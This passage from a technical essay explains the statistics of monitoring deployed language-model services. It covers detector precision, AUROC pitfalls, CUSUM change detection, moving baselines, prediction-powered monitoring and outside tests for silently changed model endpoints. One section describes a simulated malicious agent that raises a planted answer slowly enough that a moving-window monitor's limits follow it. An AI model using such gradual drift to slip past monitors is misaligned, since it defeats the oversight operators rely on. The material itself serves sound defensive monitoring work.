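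Using a more accurate judge may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. It probably helps more to give the judge different evidence, such as the shop's full returns policy instead of the help pages that misled the agent. Anthropic's low-compute detector uses the model's internal activations, and in Anthropic's tests it caught things that a text classifier missed, and vice versa.

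A cascade also loses faults. The lightweight detector misses 10 of the 100 and the judge discards another nine, so overall recall falls to 81%. Improving the judge cannot recover the 10 that never reach it. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this loss for a detector of pop-ups on web pages. A lightweight filter that halved the traffic to the main model discarded about a third of the real pop-ups, and the developers recommended running the main model on every page. Such losses are also hard to notice in production. If staff checked 1,000 unflagged interactions a day at random, they would find one missed fault about every 99 days.

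### What an alarm has to be worth

A precision below 1% isn't always a reason to turn a detector off. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose whichever action has the lower expected cost. Let $R$ be the cost of a review and $M$ the cost of a missed fault, and assume that a review always finds the fault in time to prevent the damage. Reviewing costs $R$ whether or not there is a fault. Not reviewing costs $M$ with probability $p$, the chance that the interaction is faulty. A review is therefore worthwhile when

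$$p \ge \frac{R}{M}$$

If two minutes of a reviewer's time cost $1 and a wrong answer about a refund costs the shop $50, the staff should review anything with at least a 2% chance of being faulty. For an agent that might delete a customer's records at a cost of $5,000, the threshold is 0.02%. Reviewing the 10,089 alarms in the worked example costs $10,089 and prevents 90 faults, so it saves money if a fault costs more than about $112. Even then, the operator might save more by raising the alarm threshold, because the lowest-scoring alarms are less likely than average to be real.

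The rule requires a true probability, which a detector's score may not be. Many detectors are trained on data in which faults are common. Elkan shows how to correct for this if faulty and normal cases each look the same in production as in training. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of both gives an interaction a 99% chance of being faulty, or odds of 99 to 1. In a service with 9,999 normal interactions per fault, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, or a chance of about 1%.

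Weights on error rates need similar care. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their detectors, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so one percentage point of false positives is far more cases than one percentage point of misses. At the worked example's base rate, one missed fault would therefore count as much as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the false positive rate has the larger weight.

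### Why a high AUROC can mislead

A detector's AUROC is its chance of ranking a faulty case above a normal one, which equals its average recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.01% uses a ten-thousandth of that range, so missing every fault there would lower the detector's AUROC by at most 0.0001.

Detector A scores every fault among the million interactions above 99% of the normal ones but below the other 1%. Its AUROC is 0.99, but the staff would have to review 9,999 false alarms before reaching the first fault. Detector B scores 60 of the faults above everything else and gives the other 40 random scores. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but the staff can find 60 faults a day with no false alarms.

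More ordinary scores lead to the same problem. If the scores of faulty and normal cases follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.95, recall is 50% at a false positive rate of 1% and about 8% at 0.01%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some detectors had a high AUROC for a type of jailbreak but caught few examples at a low false positive rate. In several of these cases, recall was well below what bell curves with the same AUROC would give.

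Abbasi and colleagues' hijacking detector had an AUROC of 0.879. They calculated that, at a threshold chosen on training data, its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were hijacked, or 12 false alarms for each true one, and 0.4% if 0.1% were hijacked. They also examined eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

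Recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate is a more useful measure. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests it for costly monitoring, with 1% as an example of a low rate. For the million interactions, 1% is still far too high. One person reviewing alarms for seven hours a day can handle 210 of them, so with a single reviewer the false positive rate can't be much above 0.02%. The operator should compare detectors by their recall at that rate, then calculate precision with Bayes' rule.

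### How many normal examples a test needs

A small test can't show that a detector has such a low false positive rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $n$ independent normal examples is $(1-f)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/f$, so zero false alarms in $n$ examples rules out rates above roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the operator needs to see no false alarms in about 30,000 normal examples.

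Tests of language models are usually much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to tests for harmful output. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the largest set the paper reviewed, the rate could still be as high as 0.14%. One detector tested by Abbasi and colleagues raised no false alarms in 825 normal sessions, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, a million interactions a day would produce about 4,000 false alarms.

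*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42% for a filter on users' requests, based on one false alarm in 238 harmless examples. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%, which is roughly 100 to 23,000 false alarms a day in the worked example. Measuring a rate of 0.01% to within about a fifth of its value requires around 100 false alarms, which takes a million normal examples. The examples have to be independent, so 1,000 reruns of 1,000 prompts would not be enough.

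The operator can find an upper limit on the false positive rate from its own traffic, which can reach a million interactions in a day, without labelling any of it. If a threshold produces 190 alarms in 1,000,000 interactions, the false positive rate that day was at most about 0.019%, even if every alarm was false. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires known faults. To collect 100 of them by random sampling, staff would have to read about a million interactions, which would take more than 33,000 hours. Writing faulty examples or planting them in the traffic takes less time, but the recall measured on those may not hold for real faults that look different.

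## The statistics of detecting a change in a stream of interactions

If the shop's agent used to refuse 2% of requests and now refuses 3%, no single refusal reveals the change, because two in three would have happened anyway. The operator has to combine evidence from thousands of interactions and decide how much should trigger an alarm.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, replaces the question "Is this answer good?" with "Has the system's behavior changed?" Each completed interaction yields a score $Z_t$, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, the length of the answer, or a rating from an LLM judge. A formula turns all the scores so far into a running statistic $W_t$. The alarm sounds at the first interaction where that statistic exceeds a threshold $b$:

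$$\tau = \min\{t : W_t(Z_1, \ldots, Z_t) > b\}$$

The operator chooses $b$ to keep false alarms rare when the system is behaving as it did in a reference period. This formulation lets operators of language models use methods that statisticians have developed for factories since the 1920s, though Xie reports no experiments.

### The CUSUM algorithm

The oldest of these methods, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits. It works well for large, sudden changes, but it ignores earlier measurements, so it treats ten slightly high days in a row as no stronger evidence of a change than one.

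The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) algorithm, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up. It needs two probability distributions for the score: $f_0$ for normal behaviour and $f_1$ for the change the operator wants to detect. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Start the running sum at zero: $W_0 = 0$.
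2. For each new score $X_n$, compute the log-likelihood ratio $\ell(X_n) = \ln \frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}$. This is positive if the score is more probable after the change than before it, and negative if it is less probable.
3. Add the result to the sum, and replace a negative sum with zero: $W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n))$.
4. If $W_n \ge b$, raise an alarm. Otherwise, return to step 2.

While nothing has changed, the average increment is negative, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average increment is positive and the sum climbs. Without the reset in step 3, a year of normal traffic would push the sum so far below zero that a real change would take months to bring it back up.

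### A refusal rate that rises from 2% to 3%

For the shop's refusals, $f_0$ gives a refusal a probability of 0.02 and $f_1$ gives it 0.03. A refusal therefore adds ln(0.03/0.02) = +0.405 to the sum, and any other answer adds ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.0103. A short stretch of traffic might look like this:

| Interaction | Refusal? | Increment | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.0103 | 0 (reset) |
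| 2 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.405 |
| 3 | No | −0.0103 | 0.395 |
| 4 | No | −0.0103 | 0.385 |
| 5 | Yes | +0.405 | 0.790 |

About 40 other answers cancel one refusal in the sum. At a refusal rate of 2%, there are 49 other answers for each refusal, so the sum tends to fall. At 3%, there are only about 32, so the sum tends to rise.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM amounts to starting a new test at every interaction and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests rejects the idea that nothing has changed, a result that *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (2023) extends. Each test tracks a likelihood ratio that starts at 1. A refusal multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.97/0.98. While the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

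$$0.02 \times 1.5 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.97}{0.98} = 1$$

The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and the chance that it ever grows a millionfold is at most one in a million. If a new test starts at each interaction, the average run length between false alarms is at least a million interactions. The running sum is on a logarithmic scale, so its threshold is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

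After the change, the sum grows on average by

$$0.03 \times 0.4055 - 0.97 \times 0.01026 \approx 0.0022$$

per interaction. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart. Dividing 13.8 by the unrounded value gives a detection delay of about 6,200 interactions, or nine minutes in a service with a million interactions a day. By then the operator has seen about 187 refusals instead of the expected 125.

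Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Making them a hundred times rarer would add about 2,100 interactions to the delay. The size of the change affects the delay much more. Halving a small change makes the delay about four times as long. The table gives delays for charts with a threshold of 13.8, each designed to detect the new rate shown.

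| Refusal rate after the change (2% before) | Interactions until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 160 |
| 4% | 1,700 |
| 3% | 6,200 |
| 2.2% | 140,000 |

The guaranteed average run length of a million is a lower limit, and in this example the actual average is several hundred million. By the usual approximation for small changes, a threshold of about 7.5 would give an average run length of roughly a million and cut the delay to about 3,000 interactions. An operator can find such a threshold by simulating healthy traffic. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so even with an average run length of a million, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100,000 interactions.

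A threshold that is too low is easy to spot in a simulation. In one run by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a series of noisy measurements rose by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th measurement. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 measurements later, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

Lorden also proved that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms have to be very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes this result. The proof assumes that the operator knows both distributions, but in practice nobody knows in advance how far a refusal rate will rise. If a chart targets a rate of 3%, its sum tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 2.5%, so it could take a very long time to react to a rise to 2.3%. The operator can run several charts for changes of different sizes,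 or use an average that gives recent scores more weight, which doesn't need $f_1$.

### When a change affects few requests

Suppose the refusal rate rises from 2% to 3% for only 0.8% of requests, the share that one real fault affected at first. The overall refusal rate then rises from 2% to 2.008%. The chart designed to detect a rise to 3% would be no use, because its sum would still tend to fall. Even a chart designed for a rise to 2.008% would need about 85 million interactions to reach a threshold of 13.8, or 85 days at a million a day.

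Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. Even if the operator accepted a false alarm every million interactions on average, detecting a real change would still take about 700,000 interactions, and an alarm would be only weak evidence that anything had changed.

The refusal rate among the affected requests rises from 2% to 3%. If the operator monitors those requests as a separate segment, CUSUM needs about 6,200 of them to detect the change. The service handles 780,000 interactions in that time, so detection takes 19 hours instead of the 85 days it takes on a chart of all requests. In general, if a small change affects a share $s$ of requests, the delay grows with $1/s^2$ on a chart of all requests but only with $1/s$ on a chart of the segment.

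The operator rarely knows beforehand which segment will fail, so it has to monitor many, which can produce far more false alarms. Suppose the shop splits its traffic into 125 equal segments and checks each segment's refusal rate every hour against limits of three standard deviations. If the rates follow a bell curve, 0.27% of values fall outside these limits even when nothing is wrong. A single chart of all the traffic would be checked 24 times a day and give a false alarm about every 15 days. The 125 charts would need 3,000 checks a day and give about eight false alarms a day.

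With CUSUM, the limit on false alarms depends on whether the segments overlap. If each interaction belongs to one segment, 125 charts, each with an average run length of a million, together produce at most one false alarm per million interactions, the same limit as for a single chart. But an operator may split the same traffic by language, product and model version, and track several signals for each. If every interaction updates 60 charts, the limit rises to 60 false alarms per million interactions. Raising the threshold to ln(60,000,000) = 17.9 brings the limit back to one, but increases the detection delay for the affected segment from 6,200 of its interactions to 8,100.

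That is small compared with 85 days, but segmentation has other limits. A segment with 50 interactions a day would take four months to supply 6,200. The segments also have to separate the affected interactions from the rest. If a fault depends on which server answered the request, and the log doesn't record the server, splitting the traffic by language or product won't isolate it.

### Comparing whole distributions

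Some changes affect the mix of answers more than any single rate. For example, the shop's agent might start to offer vouchers where it used to offer refunds. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run the same prompt many times and measure the distance between the resulting distributions of answers. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answers of type $i$ before and after, the total variation distance is

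$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

This is the share of answers that would have to move to another type to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$:

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence are both 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times to name the best music album ever. It named *The Dark Side of the Moon* 90% of the time and *Abbey Road* 10% of the time. After a message that described the user as American, the shares were 36% and 64%. Between the two sets of answers, the total variation distance is 0.54 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.245.

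By the same measures, the rise in refusals from 2% to 3% is tiny, with a total variation distance of 0.01 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0007. Total variation gives a one-point change in refusals the same weight as a one-point change in any other outcome, so a serious change in a rare outcome can produce a smaller distance than a harmless change in a common one. The operator should therefore track rare, serious outcomes separately. Neither measure shows whether a change is for better or worse.

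Sampling noise makes the distance larger than zero even when nothing has changed. Two sets of 50 answers from the same 90/10 distribution are typically about 0.05 apart. The noise grows with the number of possible outcomes, so a limit that suits two possible albums would be too tight for eleven.

Because wording varies much more than meaning, the operator also has to group answers by meaning before comparing them. In one test by Garcia-Lorite and Merino, all 50 answers were worded differently but named only five albums between them. A second set of 50 would probably share few of those wordings, so comparing the raw text would give a distance near 1 even for a healthy system.

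Grouping answers into categories can introduce errors. In a test on credit risk, some answers began with the wrong category and then gave the right one. For one prompt, counting the first category made some answers look wrong, even though every final category was correct.

Embeddings make it possible to compare interactions without sorting them into categories. Xie and colleagues describe a chart based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much more similar items are within each of two samples than between them. The chart compares the latest block of data with several blocks from the reference period. For the shop, it could detect the smartwatch questions before anyone had created a category for them.

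### Fixed and moving baselines

For monitoring over time, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest measuring the distance from either the original baseline or the previous period. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as products and customers change, while a moving baseline, such as the last four weeks, stays current but can hide a slow decline.

Suppose the shop has 10,000 interactions a day and its refusal rate climbs steadily from 2% to 3% over 100 days. On any day, the average of the previous 28 days is only about 0.15 percentage points below the current rate. Random variation in the daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, so an alarm set at three standard deviations from that average would rarely go off. By the end, the rate is one percentage point, or about seven standard deviations, above the original baseline.

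Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested both kinds of baseline on simulated groups of agents. Five agents answered questions and learned from each other's answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so healthy agents had to change too. The researchers reduced the behaviour of the whole group to one number per step, and raised an alarm when that number left the limits

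$$\hat{\mu} \pm k\hat{\sigma}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference window. With a fixed window, from step 100 to step 300, the chart gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned. With a moving window of the last 200 steps, it mostly stayed quiet.

The researchers then made one agent malicious. From step 400, it gave a planted answer increasingly often, eventually 75% of the time. When this increase took 10 steps, the moving-window chart clearly detected it. When it took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved along with the behaviour, and the values stayed largely within them. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly in this case and settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

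Helm and colleagues also proved that a moving window limits the time available for detection. If a change is sudden and lasting, a window of $w$ steps contains only data from after the change once $w$ steps have passed. From then on, the chance of an alarm is the same as if nothing had changed. An operator with a four-week window therefore has four weeks to notice such a change before it becomes part of the baseline.

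CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its baseline from a moving window, though it can keep some of the evidence that built up as the change entered the window. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM also adds up legitimate changes and gives false alarms. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack.

The simulation was small, and the researchers computed each step's number using data from later steps, which a live monitor wouldn't have. But the weakness comes from the moving average itself, so it also applies to a single agent and to unintended drift. A reasonable compromise is to use the moving baseline to detect sudden changes and the fixed one to review periodically how far the system has moved. Someone would then have to decide whether the accumulated change was intended.

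### Tests that allow constant checking

A conventional statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate assumes that the operator looks at the data once. If the operator runs such a test on each day's new data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. Repeatedly testing a growing dataset also pushes the false alarm rate above 5%.

An anytime-valid test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the operator checks. The fair game from the refusal example is one such test. If nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An operator that raises an alarm at 20 can therefore check after every interaction and stop at any time without exceeding a 5% chance of a false alarm.

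A single test of this kind is slow to detect a change in a service that has been healthy for a long time. After 100,000 interactions at a 2% refusal rate, the logarithm of the ratio has fallen to about −194. If the rate then rises to 3%, the test needs about 89,000 more interactions to reach the alarm level. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting the logarithm to zero whenever it falls below zero, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. It will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator can control only how often false alarms occur.

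The method in *E-detectors* (2022) starts a new anytime-valid test at every interaction and adds up the evidence from all of them. The total reaches the alarm level sooner than any single test would, so the method detects a change faster than Lorden's scheme while still guaranteeing a minimum average run length. The operator doesn't need to know the exact distribution of scores before or after the change.

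### Few human labels, many model labels

Refusals are easy to count, but the operator usually cares more about wrong answers, and people have to read answers to find those. An LLM judge can label far more answers than people can, but it makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of model labels. In its simplest form, the estimate is

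$$\text{error rate} = J_{\text{unlabelled}} + (H_{\text{labelled}} - J_{\text{labelled}})$$

where $J$ is the error rate according to the judge and $H$ is the error rate according to people. Suppose the judge finds errors in 12% of 1,000 answers that nobody has checked. On another 100 answers, people find 15 errors and the judge finds 10. The judge's rate is therefore about 5 percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 17%.

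The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. But a bad judge adds noise, so the full method multiplies both $J$ terms by a weight, which it sets from recent data. If the judge's labels have little relation to the human ones, the weight falls towards zero and the method relies on the human labels.

The monitor computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since launch. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before launch plus a tolerance the operator chooses.

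In the question-answering experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model, using one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled answers per step. From step 200 they introduced harder questions, which a larger model had failed to answer. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor that used only the human labels raised one at about step 530.

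Better labelling models brought the alarm forward more. With the adjustable weight, the average alarm came at step 509 using labels from the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 using those from the strongest, GPT-4.1. With a fixed weight, the weakest model's labels helped little, bringing the alarm forward only to step 528. In a separate check with no harmful change, false alarms stayed below the researchers' 15% limit.

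The combined method saves only a modest amount of human work. Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came 170 steps after the error rate had passed the tolerated level. The main tests also allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delay. Dropping human labels altogether doesn't look safe. In a related test on image classification, the combined method raised an alarm about 160 steps after the tolerated level was passed, while a monitor without labels raised none during the test.

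Another part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since launch. When the error rate jumps, the average takes ten times as long to pass the tolerated level if the healthy period before the jump was ten times as long. A service that has run well for a year would need to restart the average regularly or combine this kind of estimate with a method like CUSUM. Each restart begins a new test, which adds another chance of a false alarm.

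### Where the assumptions fail

The guarantees for CUSUM in the refusal example hold only if interactions are independent, and real interactions often aren't. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed their results into later prompts. A customer whose request is refused may also try again twice and get two more refusals.

If outcomes always come in identical groups of three, CUSUM counts the same evidence three times, and its threshold of 13.8 works like one of only 4.6. The average run length falls from several hundred million interactions to about 170,000, which means roughly six false alarms a day in a service with a million daily interactions. The operator can reduce this problem by counting each session once. Xie and colleagues also describe a version of CUSUM that uses the probability of each score given all the earlier ones, but it requires a model of how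 the scores depend on each other.

The baseline may also be wrong. If the shop measured its 2% refusal rate in a quiet month and the normal rate is 2.5%, the running sum tends to rise even though nothing has changed, and the chart would give a false alarm about every 35,000 interactions. No change detector will find a fault that was already there when the operator recorded the baseline. For example, if the agent has always given the wrong return period for opened headphones, its error rate never changes.

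Prediction-powered monitoring makes fewer assumptions about how the error rate changes over time, but the human-labelled answers still have to be a random sample of the same traffic as the unlabelled ones. If staff label only the answers that customers complain about, the correction will be wrong. The method also treats the human labels as correct, although raters often disagree.

A change in the mix of questions, such as extra questions about returns after Christmas, can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the agent refuses 1% of questions about orders and 5% of questions about product safety. If a news story about battery fires raises the share of safety questions from a quarter to half, the overall refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%, and CUSUM raises an alarm just as it would for a real fault. Separate charts for the two kinds of question would show no change, though they wouldn't cover a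 topic that nobody had asked about before. The operator can remove this source of variation by sending the system the same prompts at regular intervals. Outside testers do this on live APIs, with their own alarm rule.

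## Fixed-prompt tests: detecting a changed model from outside

Suppose the shop rents its language model from a provider, which can change the model, the serving software or the hardware without notice. If the answers in the shop's logs grow longer, the provider may have changed something, or customers may be asking harder questions. To find out which, the shop can send a fixed set of prompts every hour or day, always with the same settings. Customers don't affect these prompts, so if the answers change by more than ordinary variation, the cause is in the system.

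The tester needs only an ordinary account with the provider. An endpoint is the address at which a provider serves a particular model. Comparing an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones reveals changes since testing began. Comparing them with answers from a trusted reference, such as the model developer's own service, can also reveal a fault that was there from the start.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

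*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions across eight tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

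In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common view that this study proved GPT-4 was getting worse. They argued that it measured behaviour, not ability, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. The first version of the study had also tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task.

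The figures above come from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found a large drop. The two tests probably gave different results for the March version because Chen and colleagues included composites with small factors, such as even numbers, which are easy to identify, and Narayanan and Kapoor left them out. The June score of 51% is about what a model would get by always answering "composite".

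The programming result changed more. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which look good on a web page but stop the program from running. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The model had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Software that ran the answers directly would still have broken, so an operator would want to know about the change, but could fix the problem with a line of code that strips the marks, without switching models.

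Any fixed-prompt test needs to compare the change between versions with the variation between runs of the same version, and the study did this for a survey of opinions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June. Two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so random variation doesn't explain most of the change.

However, OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different, so the study couldn't show whether providers change models silently. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to monitoring by asking ChatGPT the same questions at daily and monthly intervals.

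### Comparing samples of whole answers

Test questions with known answers cover only a small part of what users ask. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compared samples of whole answers from two systems, so nobody had to decide which answers were correct. In their main test, they used 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia to continue in up to 50 tokens. They collected about ten answers per prompt from each system at temperature 1.

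They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt as the share of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the systems is then the maximum mean discrepancy, computed from the average similarities $\bar{k}$:

$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AB}$$

Suppose two answers from system A agree at 24% of positions on average, two answers from system B agree at 28%, and an answer from A agrees with one from B at 20%. The distance between the systems is then 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.12. The test raises an alarm if two samples of answers from the same system would rarely be that far apart.

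With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected altered versions of five models in a median of 77.4% of trials. Some versions were quantised, meaning they stored the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in their text.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Llama models at nine companies. Meta publishes the weights for these models, so the researchers could run the originals themselves. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

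A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were.

The test also works only if most answers come from the changed model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a model with answers from its quantised version. When only 20% came from the quantised version, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have with no change. On smaller models, it detected quantisation in fewer than 20% of trials, even when every answer came from the quantised version.

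### Tracking log probabilities

Cost has limited how often anyone runs such tests. One public project put benchmark questions to five models four times a day and gave up after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their own method needs one token of output per request:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x". Request a single token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
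2. Collect the same number of responses from two periods, for example ten from each.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

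5. Pool all 20 responses, split them at random into two groups of ten, and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times. The share of random splits with an $S$ at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose the lists contain three tokens, whose average log probabilities move from −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 to −0.6, −1.4 and −2.6. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so $S$ is 0.2. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an $S$ of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and a change is likely. This permutation test shows how large $S$ can get from noise alone, including rounding differences from changing batch sizes.

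A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning (further training) or quantisation usually changes weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities even for unrelated prompts. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, raised the AUROC by only about 0.01.

In a laboratory test, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them on 1 to 512 examples, adding random noise to their weights, or deleting some of the weights. They then compared log probability tracking with model equality testing and with accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

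| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), but the difference in cost is clear. Log probability tracking was also better at detecting small changes, reaching an AUROC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were missing, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

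The yearly costs are for one response per prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting ten responses to each prompt after a change takes ten hours. Collecting them within one hour would cost ten times as much.

### Setting an alarm for 189 live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. One test per endpoint per hour is 4,536 tests a day. At the usual 5% significance level, about 227 of them would be false alarms if no provider changed anything.

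They used a much stricter rule. Each hour, they computed $S$ between two adjacent blocks of 24 hourly responses. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0.

The two conditions prevent different kinds of false alarm. On a very steady endpoint, $S$ might average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A trivial shift to 0.17 would then be 12 standard deviations above the average, but still far below the required 1.0. An $S$ of 1.0 means the log probabilities have moved by 1 on average, equivalent to multiplying or dividing a probability by about 2.7. On a noisy endpoint, $S$ might average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. An occasional spike could then pass 1.0, but the threshold would be 1.6, which is 12 standard deviations above the average.

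The researchers had no confirmed changes to calibrate against, so they set the threshold at twelve standard deviations to report only the most obvious changes. On a bell curve, a value exceeds six standard deviations only about once in a billion times, but that figure is a poor guide here. Consecutive values of $S$ share nearly all their data, and an endpoint that switches between different servers can produce jumps that a bell curve doesn't predict.

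The strict rule makes the method much less sensitive. In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but such a small change would probably move $S$ by much less than 1.0. Because the rule compares adjacent days, it could also miss a change that a provider phases in over several weeks. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that CUSUM, which adds up small shifts, might work better, but they didn't test it.

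The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them were on models with published weights, where users might expect the most stability. The rule flagged none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the suspected changes were real or how many changes the rule missed. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI wouldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

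### When the provider returns only text

Most providers don't return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them on request. In September 2025, OpenAI also began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which made the method more expensive there.

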